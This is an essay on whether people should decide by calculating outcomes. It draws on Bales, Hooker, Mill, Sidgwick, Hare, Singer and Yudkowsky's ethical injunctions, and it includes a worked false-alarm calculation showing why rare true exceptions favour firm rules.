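# Is consequentialist reasoning suited to human minds? The case against calculating outcomes, the alternatives, and the evidence

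## Judging by results and deciding by results

Consequentialism is a family of moral theories on which the rightness of what people do depends on how good the results are. Its classic form, which still has many defenders, is utilitarianism, the doctrine of the British philosophers Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. Many philosophers, including most consequentialists, think people would be bad at living by working out the results of each option and picking the best, even though accepting such a theory might seem to require it. In their view, people know too little, favour themselves and would lose the trust of others.

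Jeff Kaufman's *Commonsense Good, Creative Good* (2023) gives the example of a vegan who has a bad meal at a vegan restaurant. Normally she would post a bad review, but that might send readers to restaurants that serve meat. So perhaps, for the animals' sake, she should post nothing, or even post a good review she doesn't believe. When she thinks further, the false review looks like a bad idea. Diners who trust it may conclude that even highly rated vegan food is terrible. If many vegans give five stars to everything, the good vegan restaurants can't stand out, the cooking gets worse and fewer people stick to the diet. Readers who catch vegans lying about food may also wonder whether they lie about health. But she could change her mind again, since one review among two hundred may have none of these effects.

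Kaufman believes that outcomes determine whether an action is a good idea. But he thinks reasoning from outcomes is unhelpful in daily life, because it easily leads to clever, counterintuitive answers that people would reject after more thought or a talk with others. He advises reviewing restaurants as a customer.

### The theory and its arithmetic

Act-consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has better results. Utilitarians add that well-being is the only thing that makes results better or worse, and that everyone's well-being counts equally. *Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston, 2014) illustrates this with an agent who could do any of seven acts, each leading to a different world. The act that leads to the world with the most total well-being is right, and the other six are wrong. If several worlds tie for the most, any of the acts that lead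 to them is right. The total includes the well-being of every creature capable of it, in all places and at all times. Eggleston remarks that the precise moral value of some acts more than two thousand years old is still changing, because Plato's dialogues still please or annoy students.

Nobody can inspect whole worlds before acting, and a standard of this kind can lead to harsh verdicts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, Alice buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager, and the teenager dies when the bus has a freak accident. If actual results decide the matter, Alice acted wrongly. Some utilitarians accept this and add that she deserves no blame. Others judge acts by their likely results, and the usual tool for that is expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. With outcomes worth v1, v2 and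 so on, and probabilities p1, p2 and so on, the sum is

expected value = (p1 × v1) + (p2 × v2) + …

Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, works through an act with two possible outcomes. One is worth +5 and has a probability of 40%, and the other is worth −3 and has a probability of 60%, so the act's expected value is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. If the only alternative is to do nothing, which is worth 0, the act is slightly better. It breaks even when the good outcome has a probability of 37.5%, so someone who has overestimated that probability by three percentage points has chosen the wrong option.

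Hooker lists three possible sources for the probabilities in the calculation: the agent's own beliefs, the beliefs common among the people around the agent, and the available evidence. The choice matters for anyone worried about self-deception, because if the agent's own beliefs set the probabilities, someone who has talked himself into an optimistic forecast has still calculated correctly.

Hooker simply stipulates his +5 and −3. Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), tried to say what such figures would measure. He listed seven factors that fix the value of a pleasure or a pain:

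- its intensity
- its duration
- its certainty or uncertainty
- its propinquity, or nearness in time
- its fecundity, the chance that more of the same kind will follow
- its purity, the chance that the opposite kind will not follow
- its extent, the number of people who feel it

Bentham then explained how to add up the pleasures and pains. The person doing the calculation starts with one of the people the act affects most directly, puts a value on each pleasure and pain it first produces and each that comes afterwards, and subtracts the total pain from the total pleasure. They then do the same for everyone else affected and add the results together. For the restaurant review, the next diner's disappointment is near and fairly certain. The damage to trust in vegans is remote and uncertain but could extend to a great many people, and the vegan would want to count the effects on animals too.

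Bentham conceded that the full calculation is impractical. "It is not to be expected that this process should be strictly pursued", he wrote, before every moral judgement or every act of a legislature or court. But he still treated it as the model of good moral thought. He thought it could be "always kept in view", and that the closer people's actual thinking came to it, the more exact that thinking would be. Later consequentialists agreed that the calculation is impractical, but they also stopped treating it as the model.

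### Two jobs for a moral theory

The argument that allowed them to do so comes from R. Eugene Bales's *Act-utilitarianism* (1971), which he also published in Polish as *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973). Critics had objected that nobody could live by act-utilitarianism. Some pointed out that, in an emergency, a man who sits down to compare the merits of saving and not saving a drowning swimmer has in effect decided not to save him. Others argued that the theory leads to an infinite regress. Suppose an agent must choose between A and B. The agent could also calculate which is better, so calculating is a third option, C. Choosing among A, B and C then requires another calculation, which is a fourth option, D, and so on without end.

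The American philosopher Richard Brandt gave a subtler example. A Frenchman is living in wartime England, where the government has asked everyone to save gas and electricity by heating rooms to no more than 50°F. He reasons that most of the English will comply, that a few warm rooms can't affect the war, and that he would be much more comfortable at 70°F. He concludes that turning up the heat does the most good. If everyone in England reasoned this way, the country would lose the war.

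Bales replied that these objections confuse two things a moral theory might provide. One is what philosophers now call a criterion of rightness, which identifies what makes right acts right. The other is a decision procedure, the method a person uses to decide what to do. The two are logically independent, so the right act could always be the one with the best results even if people who estimate and compare results hardly ever find it. Bales compared the position with physics. A woman in a burning building who starts to calculate whether a jump from an upper floor would kill her will die in the flames, but nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws are false, or even useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further with an example in which aiming directly at the best result fails even with plenty of time. An investment is good because of its total return, but most investors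 may do best to buy an index fund and stop hunting for the highest return.

Bales claimed less for the distinction than some later writers have. He defended only versions of act-utilitarianism on which actual results count, and he did not argue that the theory is true. He admitted that he had no idea how an act-utilitarian could identify the best act in every case, and he advised looking at what had proved useful in similar situations. He thought a true criterion would still help in practice, because people could use it to measure how well their rules of thumb were working.

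When expected results are the standard, method and standard conflict less often, but Hooker shows that they still can. Suppose your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday, and you did. She and your colleagues were elsewhere, so a lie would almost certainly go undetected, while the truth will annoy her and harm your relationship. Suppose also that you could calculate the expected results in the few seconds available, and that lying has the better ones. Nearly every consequentialist would advise you to follow a rule against lying that allows exceptions only to prevent disasters. If you take that advice and tell the truth, you have used the best available method and done something wrong by the act-consequentialist standard. Philosophers disagree about whether a theory with this result is acceptable, and Hooker's own theory is partly an attempt to avoid it.

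Bales's distinction means that arguments against calculating outcomes do not by themselves count against consequentialism. Even a proof of consequentialism would leave open whether anyone should calculate.

### The naive consequentialist

A naive consequentialist, as the term is used here, takes case-by-case estimates of results as a decision procedure and acts on them even against ordinary moral rules. The EA Forum's *Naive vs. sophisticated consequentialism* records both a stricter use of "naive" and a looser one, in which a naive consequentialist counts the immediate effects of an act and overlooks indirect ones, such as a loss of trust. (The forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) In Kaufman's restaurant example, the vegan is no longer naive in the looser sense once she has thought through the three further effects. She is still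 naive in the sense used here if she would post the false review whenever her estimate favored it.

Richard Chappell (2022), in *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism*, defends utilitarianism but calls the naive procedure "clearly daft" and says no sound utilitarian advocates it. This is close to right as a report on the literature, but Bales quotes J. J. C. Smart, a prominent act-utilitarian, writing in 1961 that the theory was meant to provide a method for deciding what to do, at least when people really deliberate. Smart was happy for them to rely on rules of thumb the rest of the time. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker describes an act-consequentialist standard paired with a calculating procedure as the simplest and most obvious version of the view. People new to consequentialism can easily come away with that version, whatever its professional defenders recommend.

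### Four problems with calculating

Hooker makes the case against the calculating procedure under four heads, and he considers each of them "enough to condemn" it for everyday use.

He begins with ignorance. To compare expected values, an agent has to know what the options are, what might follow from each, how good or bad those outcomes would be, and how probable they are, and any of this knowledge may be missing. Kaufman's vegan overlooked the option of speaking quietly to the owner. She also didn't know how likely a disappointed diner was to write off vegan food, and had no obvious way to find out. How much anyone can foresee is partly a question of evidence, but a consequentialist can press this objection only so far, because the claim that calculating leads to worse results than following rules is itself an estimate of results. If people were wholly unable to make such estimates, they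 could not know this one to be true. The objection therefore requires that people can judge the results of a general practice, which has a track record, better than those of a single act, which has none.

Even when the information exists, getting it takes time. Hooker imagines choosing between two inexpensive bicycles for the ride to work. He doesn't know which is the better buy, but he is fairly confident that the difference is small. While he researches the question he keeps walking, which takes an extra forty-five minutes every working day. Over three months he loses about forty-five hours, far more time than the better bicycle's advantage could be worth to him. The example also answers some of the worry about the regress that Bales described. Hooker does not have to calculate whether to calculate, because a rough sense that little is at stake is enough to stop him. By the same reasoning,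 a long inquiry may be well worthwhile when the stakes are high and there is time for it.

The third problem is bias, because people tend to underestimate the size and probability of the harm to others when a decision would benefit themselves. In Hooker's numerical example, a shift of three points in a probability removed the whole case for acting, and few people could detect a bias of that size in their own forecasts. More information does not obviously help, since a biased person also chooses which information to look for and when to stop looking.

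Hooker's last problem, the need for assurance, would arise even if some of the people who calculated were honest. Everyone knows that self-interest distorts people's estimates. Suppose everyone also knew that others decide by expected value, and would steal, lie, break promises or use violence whenever they had convinced themselves it was for the best. Hooker argues that it would then be wise to spend much of one's time and money on self-protection, and that people would have little reason to believe what others said or to make agreements that relied on others doing their part later. Eggleston reports a related objection that does not depend on selfishness. If people treat every choice as a fresh opportunity to maximise, nobody can count on anyone to stick to a plan.

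"Everyday use" is an important qualification because the four problems do not apply equally to other decisions. The time and effort of calculating become less important as the stakes rise. Assurance matters most when other people are relying on the agent's word or restraint, and less when the agent is, say, choosing which of two charities to give to. Amanda Askell (2017) makes a similar allowance in *Act utilitarianism: criterion of rightness vs. decision procedure*, where she says that deciding by the utilitarian standard damages trust and cooperation, but that the damage is sometimes smaller. The effect of high stakes on bias is harder to judge, because they give a person more reason to calculate carefully and often more reason to want a particular answer.

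Much of this can be tested. Researchers could measure how often people lack the information they need, how far self-interest biases their estimates, and whether others stop trusting people who reason this way. They could also test the central question of whether people get better results by calculating or by some other method. Bales's distinction and the point that a sum can't be completed without all its terms are matters of logic. Hooker argues from common experience and offers no measurements. Eggleston calls the exact form of the best decision procedure for a given person "a complicated empirical question", which leaves room for the answer to vary between people.

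Five positions on how people should decide have serious defenders. The British philosopher R. M. Hare developed the two-level view, on which results are the standard of right and wrong, but people should live by sound general rules and weigh results only on reflection or in unusual cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about human rationality, argues for ethical injunctions, which are rules against doing certain things even when one's own reasoning makes them seem right. Rule-consequentialists, including Hooker, build rules into the standard itself, so that an act is right if it conforms to the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Virtue ethicists rely on practical wisdom, the trained ability to see what a situation requires, instead of calculation or another formula. A fifth group opposes all of these views and thinks that most of us calculate too little. They can cite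 Kaufman's example that people commonly call a donation "good" whether it helps a hundred people or a thousand.

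## Keeping the standard and dropping the calculation

Many act-consequentialists accept everything Hooker says against calculating. They take his four problems as objections to a method of deciding, not to their standard of rightness, and Bales's distinction lets them keep the standard while they look for a method that leads to better results. According to Hooker, virtually all consequentialists think the best results come from people having settled dispositions to follow familiar rules, such as those against assault, theft, lying and breaking promises. His own list adds duties to one's children and friends, a limited duty to help others, and an overriding rule to prevent disasters.

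### Mill's almanac

The position is much older than Bales's version of it. Nineteenth-century critics of utilitarianism complained that nobody has time to work out the effects on everyone's happiness before acting. Mill (1861), in *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of his book *Utilitarianism*, replied that one might as well say Christianity can't guide anyone because there isn't time to read the Old and New Testaments before every act. There has been plenty of time, he wrote, "namely, the whole past duration of the human species". A man tempted to steal does not have to work out whether theft makes people unhappy, because other people settled that question long ago.

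Mill's best-known comparison is with sailors. Navigation depends on astronomy, but sailors don't calculate the positions of the stars at sea. They carry the *Nautical Almanac*, a book of tables that astronomers have calculated in advance. Mill thought ordinary moral rules, such as those about lying, stealing and keeping faith, serve the same purpose. He called them secondary principles and argued that every moral theory needs them to apply its first principle, so the need for them can't count against utilitarianism in particular.

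Mill insisted that people can improve moral rules, just as astronomers can correct an almanac. He denied that the received code had any divine right, and he thought philosophers could already better it on many subjects. But he rejected skipping the rules and testing each act directly against happiness, a test he reserved for cases where secondary principles conflict. A lie, for example, weakens the liar's own regard for truth and makes everyone's word a little less reliable, and Mill thought nearly all social well-being depends on that reliability. But he allowed lies to keep information from a criminal, or bad news from someone dangerously ill, when there is no other way to withhold it. He wanted people to define the limits of such exceptions where they could, so that the exceptions would not spread.

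The comparison is weaker than Mill admits, because astronomers can check a table against the sky, but nobody can observe how much happiness a different rule about lying or marriage would have produced. Mill says that mankind has learned from experience, but he explains little about how it learned or how reliable the learning was.

Scholars also dispute whether Mill kept an act-consequentialist standard at all. He says people should abstain from certain acts, even when the results might be good, because acts of that class would do harm if people generally practised them. West (2006) reports two contributors' readings in *The Blackwell Guide to Mill's Utilitarianism*. Alan Fuchs takes Mill to be a rule-utilitarian. L. W. Sumner takes him to judge each act by its own results, but to advise people to follow useful rules because they will then do the right thing more often. The almanac argument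 works on either reading.

### How good are the inherited rules?

Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), did much more to show that ordinary morality contains the knowledge Mill credited it with. He called common-sense morality "at least unconsciously Utilitarian". His evidence was that its rules tend to promote happiness, as do the exceptions people usually make to them. He also noted that when two duties conflict, people ask which matters more to general welfare. When they disagree about exactly what a rule requires, each side argues that its own reading is more useful, even if both consider the rule self-evident.

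Moral codes also vary as this hypothesis would predict. Sidgwick repeats a report from the Scottish philosopher Dugald Stewart that South Sea Islanders treated theft as a minor offence because they needed little labour to live. Stewart had also noticed that societies with weak criminal law tolerate private killing. People also expect more courage of a soldier than of a priest, and less candour of a diplomat than of most others. These are a Victorian scholar's generalisations, some of them second-hand, and one can easily find a use for almost any custom after the fact. As far as Sidgwick could tell, the further back one looks, the less aware people were of any link between their rules and happiness, and he did not claim that they had arrived at those rules by calculating.

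Sidgwick did not think the evidence justified treating common morality as a complete set of tables. The people who formed its rules sympathized with only some of the people their actions affected. They often misunderstood causes, and so blamed the wrong conduct for their troubles. They wanted to please powerful superiors, and some followed false religions. Competition between societies may have eliminated the most damaging codes, but a code can keep a society alive without making its members as happy as they could be. Rules can also outlast the conditions that made them useful. Sidgwick added that the moral codes of other ages and countries have obvious faults, so ours presumably has faults that habit hides from us. He concluded that utilitarians have a duty to carry out "a thorough revision of these rules".

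So people still calculate, but about general rules instead of single acts, where they have more time and a longer record to consult. That helps with two of Hooker's four problems, the time and effort of calculating and the need for assurance, and to some extent with ignorance. It helps less with bias, since the people who revise a rule may be the ones it inconveniences. Sidgwick looked at professions that had relaxed some ordinary moral rule for themselves and found that they had mostly done so for their own convenience, not for the good of the community.

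### The archangel and the prole

Mill and Sidgwick say more about where good rules come from than about how one person should combine them with thinking about results. Hare worked out that combination in most detail. In *Moral Conflicts*, a lecture given three years before his book *Moral Thinking*, Hare (1978) imagined two extreme characters. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses. In any new situation he sees at once what each alternative would lead to and, without needing rules, reaches a judgement that he could accept in the position of anyone involved. Hare argued that this judgement will match the act-utilitarian's, because someone who has to accept it from every position will want whatever is best, all in all, for everyone.

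The other character is the prole, whose name comes from George Orwell's *1984*. He can't think critically about morality even when he has time, so he must get his principles from other people, by education or imitation. Hare thought everyone resembles both characters, "to limited and varying degrees and at different times".

Hare calls thinking like an archangel the critical level, and relying on trained principles and feelings the intuitive level. Principles at the intuitive level have to be fairly simple, because people can't learn very complicated ones and because a useful principle must cover many situations that differ in detail. Someone without any principles would be like a driver who had forgotten how to drive and had to decide afresh at each moment what to do with the wheel and the brake. Hare also thinks people need principles because they "cook" their reasoning under stress. Someone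 in trouble can easily believe that a lie would do him a great deal of good and others little harm, when its indirect harm is much greater than the gains.

In Hare's theory, people use critical thinking for three purposes. They use it to settle conflicts between principles, as when a father has promised his children a picnic and an old friend from Australia turns up for a single afternoon. They also use it in cases so unusual that the principles may not fit. Most importantly, they use it to choose which principles people should learn. Hare explains this choice with seat belts. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, a sensible driver always wears one, even though a belt might trap some drivers in a burning car. Hare thinks people should assess moral principles the same way, weighting the good and bad effects in each kind of case by how often such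 cases occur.

Hare used the same reasoning against a standard objection to utilitarianism, in which a sheriff can do the most good by hanging an innocent man and knows that nobody will ever find out. Most people are appalled. Hare says they should be, because a horror of killing the innocent leads people to the right answer in nearly every case they will meet, and a good upbringing will have made it strong. He concludes that their horror does not show that the utilitarian verdict on this bizarre case is false. This is a fair reply to anyone who relies on the reaction alone. But by the same reasoning, hardly any reaction to an unusual case could count as evidence against utilitarianism.

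Hare said that philosophy has no general answer to when a person should leave the rules and start thinking critically. It depends on the person's powers of thought and character at the time. People have to know themselves well enough to tell whether they can play the archangel without becoming "fallen archangels".

### The lie to the boss

In Hooker's case of the employee who left work early, the standard and the method conflict. If she followed the recommended method, she would tell her boss the truth, but lying is the right act by the act-consequentialist standard.

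An act-consequentialist might first question the calculation. Mill would include the damage to the employee's own honesty and to people's trust in each other's word. Hooker points out that discovery usually does so much harm, through blame, lost trust and perhaps punishment, that even a small chance of it can outweigh the benefit of lying. Suppose an undetected lie gains her 1 unit and a detected one loses her 100. A chance of discovery of just under 1% is then enough to cancel the expected benefit. Real conflicts between the rule and the standard are probably rarer than they seem to someone with a motive to lie. Hooker can still stipulate that the lie has the better outcome after all this is counted, and over a whole career some lies presumably would.

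At that point act-consequentialists usually accept the conflict and try to explain it. Hare distinguishes the right act, the one the archangel would choose, from the rational act, roughly the one most likely to be right. A driver who wears a seat belt has chosen rationally even if he has the rare crash in which the belt injures him. The employee's case is harder because Hooker's employee is supposed to know, before she answers, that lying has the higher expected value, whereas the driver could not have known which kind of crash he would have. To defend her honesty, an act-consequentialist has to appeal to her character. A person who would lie in this case would also lie in many others that seem the same to her, and in some of those she would be wrong about the odds.

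Hooker's main complaint concerns blame. Act-consequentialists usually hold that people should blame someone if and only if blaming her will have the best results. So an employee could use the recommended method, arrive at the right act, and still be a proper target of blame. Hooker admits that this is consistent but finds it "extremely counterintuitive". Act-consequentialists could say instead that only wrong acts without an excuse deserve blame, but then the truthful employee needs an excuse for having followed their advice. They may reply that using the best available method is an excuse. If so, calling her honesty "wrong" means only that a better option existed, which is a much weaker criticism than the word normally implies. Hooker would rather make the rules part of the standard itself, though both sides would still advise the employee to tell the truth.

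Another of Hooker's examples shows why an act-consequentialist should not simply choose the decision procedure that produces the most right acts. He compares two procedures that each lead to 1,000 acts. Under the first, 990 acts are the best available and 10 are disasters. Under the second, all 1,000 fall slightly short of the best. If each slight shortfall loses 1 unit of value, the second procedure loses 1,000 units in total. The first loses more than that if each disaster loses more than 100 units. In that case the second procedure is better, even though all 1,000 of its acts are wrong by the maximising standard.

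An act-consequentialist could still prefer the procedure with 990 right acts, if the number of right acts were what mattered. Hooker says that most choose the procedure with the greater total value, which seems truer to the spirit of the theory, and he expects both tests to recommend much the same rules in practice. The example also shows how a dangerous method can look safe. If the ten disasters fall at random among the thousand acts, someone using the riskier procedure has roughly a one in three chance of getting through the first hundred without a disaster, and if she does, she may conclude that she is good at using it.

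### Rules for most people, exceptions for a few

Act-consequentialists judge a decision method by its results, so the best method may differ from person to person. Someone unusually well informed and self-controlled might do more good with fewer rules. But if she says so openly, people with less self-control may copy her, so she has a reason to keep quiet.

Sidgwick followed this thought further than most utilitarians have wanted to. He began with easy exceptions. A voter who lies about how he voted in a secret ballot can defend a new general rule, that anyone may lie in answer to that question, because such lies protect the secrecy of the vote. Other exceptions are harmless only while they remain rare. A single traveller can cross a bridge that would collapse under an army, and one person can choose celibacy because most people won't. Sidgwick saw no formal reason why breaking a moral rule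 could not also be harmless when it is rare. It could then be right to do something in secret that would be wrong if done openly, or to recommend conduct to some people that it would be wrong to teach to others. He added that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

But he thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that a secret exception would do no harm, and he noted that concealment damages the habit of honesty. He believed the problem would vanish in a community made up entirely of enlightened utilitarians, since nobody there could expect others to follow different principles from his own.

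The philosopher Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Peter Singer, a leading utilitarian, explains the charge in an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, which the economist Bryan Caplan reprinted in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*. Williams had in mind officials who teach simple rules to the people they govern, privately think they are too sophisticated to be bound by those rules, and hide it when they break them. Singer agrees that the colonial attitude is objectionable but denies that secrecy requires it. An act can do more good if it is kept secret, even when the person doing it claims no right to rule anyone.

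De Lazari-Radek and Singer's *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010) defends Sidgwick's view as something that consequentialism does seem to imply. In the paper's example, which Walker quotes to Singer in a podcast interview, people who hear that they must give the poor everything they can spare may give up on ethics altogether, so it might do more good to tell them that 10% of their income is enough. Singer confirms that this would be a case of esoteric morality, if the factual assumption behind it holds. The secrecy is mild, since he discusses it openly on the podcast and would tell anyone who asked that the figure should be higher for those willing to give more.

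Caplan, in *Singer and the Noble Lie*, is less comfortable with it. He suspects that Singer lowered his public demands because the real implications of utilitarianism put people off, and he observes that a utilitarian who did this would not be a hypocrite, since the theory gives honesty no direct value. Listeners therefore can't easily tell whether a utilitarian is saying what he believes or what he thinks it useful for them to believe. Walker also asked Singer for a historical case in which such a deception had worked, noting that successful ones may have stayed hidden, and Singer could not think of one.

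A more theoretical objection is that a moral theory must be defective if it implies that people should not believe it. Derek Parfit answered this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called a theory self-effacing if it implies that people ought to bring themselves to believe some other theory. He asked readers to imagine that Satan rules the universe. Satan can't change which moral theory is true, but he can make belief in the true theory have terrible effects by that theory's own standard. The true theory would then be self-effacing but still true, whatever its content.

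Parfit shows that a theory isn't false just because believing it has bad effects. This does not answer those who think a morality must be public to count as one. Hooker takes this view in *Publicity in morality* (2010), a reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer. He holds that moral rules must be suitable for teaching, for open acknowledgement, and for justifying one's behaviour to others, and that a principle that works only while people keep it hidden is suitable for none of these. The two sides disagree about what morality is for, so estimating results cannot settle the dispute.

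Most of the two-level view holds either way. Hare could tell everyone that results justify the rules, and the rules might work just as well. Secrecy becomes necessary only when someone claims an exception that would do harm if others knew of it, and the secrecy also keeps her from hearing criticism that might have shown her she was mistaken.

### Keeping the two levels apart

Hare's theory requires people to know that their rules are tools and still feel bound by them. He disliked the phrase "rules of thumb" because an engineer who ignores one feels nothing, while a well-brought-up person who breaks a promise feels uneasy even when breaking it is right. Hare imagines smuggling a young woman, Fräulein Schmidt, out of East Germany in his luggage. He is certain that he ought to lie to the border guards, but he feels guilty when he does, and he says he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt.

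The philosopher David McNaughton objected in *Moral Vision* (1988) that nobody can divide their thinking in this way. He argued that people who regard their principles as mere guidelines will not feel the guilt felt by people who think breaking a principle is wrong in itself. Hare had already answered in *Moral Thinking* that he did his own moral thinking on two levels, so it must be possible. His example does show that it is possible for someone, but he was a professional philosopher who had spent years on the distinction. His report about himself is weak evidence of what most people would do when they had a strong reason to break a rule.

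Mill considered a version of this worry, in which critics said that a utilitarian under temptation will see more utility in breaking a rule than in keeping it. He replied that every sane moral code allows exceptions, and that all exceptions leave room for self-deception. This is true, but some codes make self-deception easier than others. Someone who believes that only a threat to life can justify a lie has to persuade herself that a life is in danger, while an act-consequentialist only has to persuade herself that the lie will do slightly more good than the truth. The two-level view is supposed to prevent this by keeping her from asking whether breaking the rule would do more good in ordinary cases, yet Hare also says that if one can ask whether a rule fits when rules conflict, one can ask it in any case.

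Hare's advice to know oneself does not remove the difficulty. The employee facing her boss would have to decide, in a few seconds and with something to gain, whether to trust her own judgment at that moment. If self-interest distorts her estimate of what the lie will do, it can also distort her estimate of her own impartiality. The guilt Hare relies on may make her hesitate, but she can't tell from it whether this is a case like Fräulein Schmidt's, in which she should lie and feel bad about it.

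Deciding in advance probably helps more. The traveller at the Berlin Wall made up his mind before he reached the guards, and the seat-belt wearer chose her policy before she got in the car. People can do their critical thinking before they know whom an exception would benefit, and can follow Mill's advice to settle the policy's limits then. They will still lack guidance in emergencies they did not foresee. Hare would have them use their own judgement in those cases if they think they can trust it.

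## Firm prohibitions for people who cannot trust their own reasoning

Yudkowsky objects to this advice because people usually still trust their judgement when it has gone wrong. In a 2008 essay series, he proposed that people adopt ethical injunctions in advance and keep to them even when convinced that an exception would be for the best. *Ethical Injunction*, the Alignment Forum's summary of the series, gives one example, a rule against bank robbery that holds even when the robber means to donate everything he takes.

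### Sincere and wrong

The argument starts from a guess about evolution. A leader who abuses power may leave more descendants, but people won't help a man to power if they can see that he means to abuse it. The surest way to look trustworthy is to be sincere. So evolution may have favoured people who sincerely want to do good but who also enjoy the usual abuses of power once they can commit them. A young revolutionary of this kind believes what he says about the old rulers being corrupt and about how he would do better, but once in power he behaves much as they did.

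Yudkowsky argues in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* that when a revolutionary believes everyone would be better off if he took over, his belief is weak evidence, because he would believe it whether or not it was true. He can't find the fault by examining his conscience either, because his picture of himself and his rivals looks to him like the way things are. But if he knows that people like him tend to go wrong here, he can adopt a rule against cheating to seize power, even for the good of the tribe.

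Yudkowsky avoided wording the rule as a ban on seizing power when this "seems" beneficial, because people would answer that in their case it really is beneficial.

Yudkowsky's evolutionary explanation is speculative, and he offers little evidence for it. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that people's mistakes tend to favour themselves, which psychologists have tested in the laboratory without assuming anything about how the bias arose. But the explanation does help him decide which acts to forbid. If the bias evolved to favour acts that benefited our ancestors, people should be most suspicious of their reasons for taking power, killing rivals or taking other people's goods. Someone who explained the bias differently might forbid different acts.

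Yudkowsky's case for these prohibitions is still consequentialist. He calls his view "reflective consequentialism" because he recommends the rules for what happens when people with unreliable minds follow them, not because he thinks they are right in themselves. He also imagines creatures with the opposite fault, who overestimate how much they harm others by benefiting themselves. They would need a rule that the ends do not prohibit the means, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

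For the same reason, he limits the argument to humans and would not apply it to a society of AIs that make well-calibrated estimates. He regards people's tendency to be corrupted by power as a specific biological adaptation, which he would not expect to appear by itself in a well-designed AI.

### Bets that occasionally blow up

Yudkowsky's second reason for injunctions would apply even to someone with no selfish bias. Some kinds of act, which he calls black swan bets, usually turn out well but occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered. *Ethical Injunctions*, his fullest essay on the subject, treats self-deception as the worst of them. Suppose a woman has been happier for years because she believes that prayer will protect her. Then she finds a lump and prays instead of going to a doctor, and that one decision does her more harm than the belief ever did her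 good. People who recommend comforting beliefs rarely have such failures in mind. Someone who has deceived herself can't even guess at the possible harm, as a liar could, because she doesn't know the truth.

As with Hooker's riskier procedure, a person's own early successes don't show that such a bet is safe, so this second argument depends on historical evidence about which kinds of act go badly wrong. For some, such as political murder, the record is long. But starting a company or trying a new medicine can also fail in ways that nobody predicted, and Yudkowsky doesn't want to ban those. So an injunction is justified only if the unforeseen harms are bad enough and common enough to outweigh what people gain when the act goes well.

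### How often a "yes" is right

Yudkowsky gives no figures, but an economist had already worked out the relevant mathematics. Ronald Heiner, in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), argued that people who often misjudge their situation may do better with fewer options, even if they lose some that would occasionally have helped. Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, explains the calculation with five quantities:

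- π, the probability that the situation is one in which the act is right
- r, the probability that the person does it when it is right
- w, the probability that the person does it when it is wrong
- g, the gain from doing it when it is right
- l, the loss from doing it when it is wrong

The person should keep the option open only if

π × r × g > (1 − π) × w × l

The left side is the expected gain from using the option well, and the right side is the expected loss from using it badly.

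Suppose, using invented numbers, that breaking a certain rule is truly best in 1 case in 1,000. A woman who thinks each case through concludes that she should break it in 90% of the cases where that is true and in 2% of the cases where it isn't. Over 100,000 cases, she spots 90 of the 100 real exceptions but also finds 1,998 false ones. She therefore concludes that she should break the rule 2,088 times, and she is right in 90 of them, or about 4.3%. If she acts every time, she makes about 22 mistakes for each success. She would do better by always keeping the rule unless an average success gains more than about 22 times what an average mistake loses.

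She gives the correct answer in about 98% of the cases she considers. But real exceptions are so rare that, even with a small rate of false alarms, her false alarms far outnumber them.

Changing one number at a time shows how much depends on each. The first row is the original case.

| Breaking the rule is truly best in | She wrongly says "yes" in | A "yes" is right | Gain needed, as a multiple of the loss |
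|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 1,000 | 2% of other cases | 4.3% of the time | 22 |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 0.2% of other cases | 31% of the time | 2.2 |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 10% of other cases | 0.9% of the time | 111 |
| 1 case in 10 | 2% of other cases | 83% of the time | 0.2 |

Fewer false alarms would help her a great deal, but getting better at spotting real exceptions would hardly help, because even if she caught all 100, a "yes" would still be right less than 5% of the time. If real exceptions were as common as in the last row, an injunction would usually stop her from doing the right thing. The case for injunctions is therefore much stronger for murder and fraud than for arriving late, where good excuses are common. Nobody has measured these rates for any serious moral rule, so people who disagree about an injunction may be disagreeing about rates that neither side knows.

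Yudkowsky's two reasons each raise a term in the formula. Self-serving bias raises w, the rate of false alarms, most of all when the person has something to gain. Black swans raise l. If the actual loss from a mistake is ten times what the woman expects, the gain has to be over 222 times the loss she expects.

But the formula supports a very strong presumption in favor of the rule, not an absolute ban. Someone who believes that a million lives depend on her will think she has far exceeded 22, or 222. If she is right about the stakes, she should act even though this particular "yes" is probably mistaken. A defender of injunctions can answer that her estimate comes from the same unreliable mind, and that people tend to exaggerate the stakes of things they want to do. I think that is a good reason to distrust her estimate, but it doesn't justify keeping the rule however large the true gain is.

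Heiner also disagrees, in effect, with Hare's advice to think critically in unusual cases. He argued that people become less reliable as their surroundings become less predictable, which would be a reason to allow themselves fewer options. Langlois illustrates this with a game in which a player gets 3 for matching another player's move and 0 for failing to, but can also choose a safe move that gives her 2 whatever the other does. Trying to match is worthwhile only if she succeeds more than two-thirds of the time, so she should play safe when the other player becomes erratic. But the safe move always gives 2 only because the game is defined that way. Keeping a promise or telling the truth is often the safe move in ordinary life, but in a strange enough situation nobody can be sure that it still is.

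### Putting one's own unreliability into the calculation

One objection is that people who know they make these errors could allow for them. A would-be bank robber could lower his estimate of the benefits to correct for his bias, add an allowance for disasters he hasn't thought of, and go ahead only if robbery still came out best. The objection is right in principle. If the woman in the illustration knew her own error rates, she would ignore nearly all her conclusions in favour of breaking the rule, and would behave much like someone who had an injunction.

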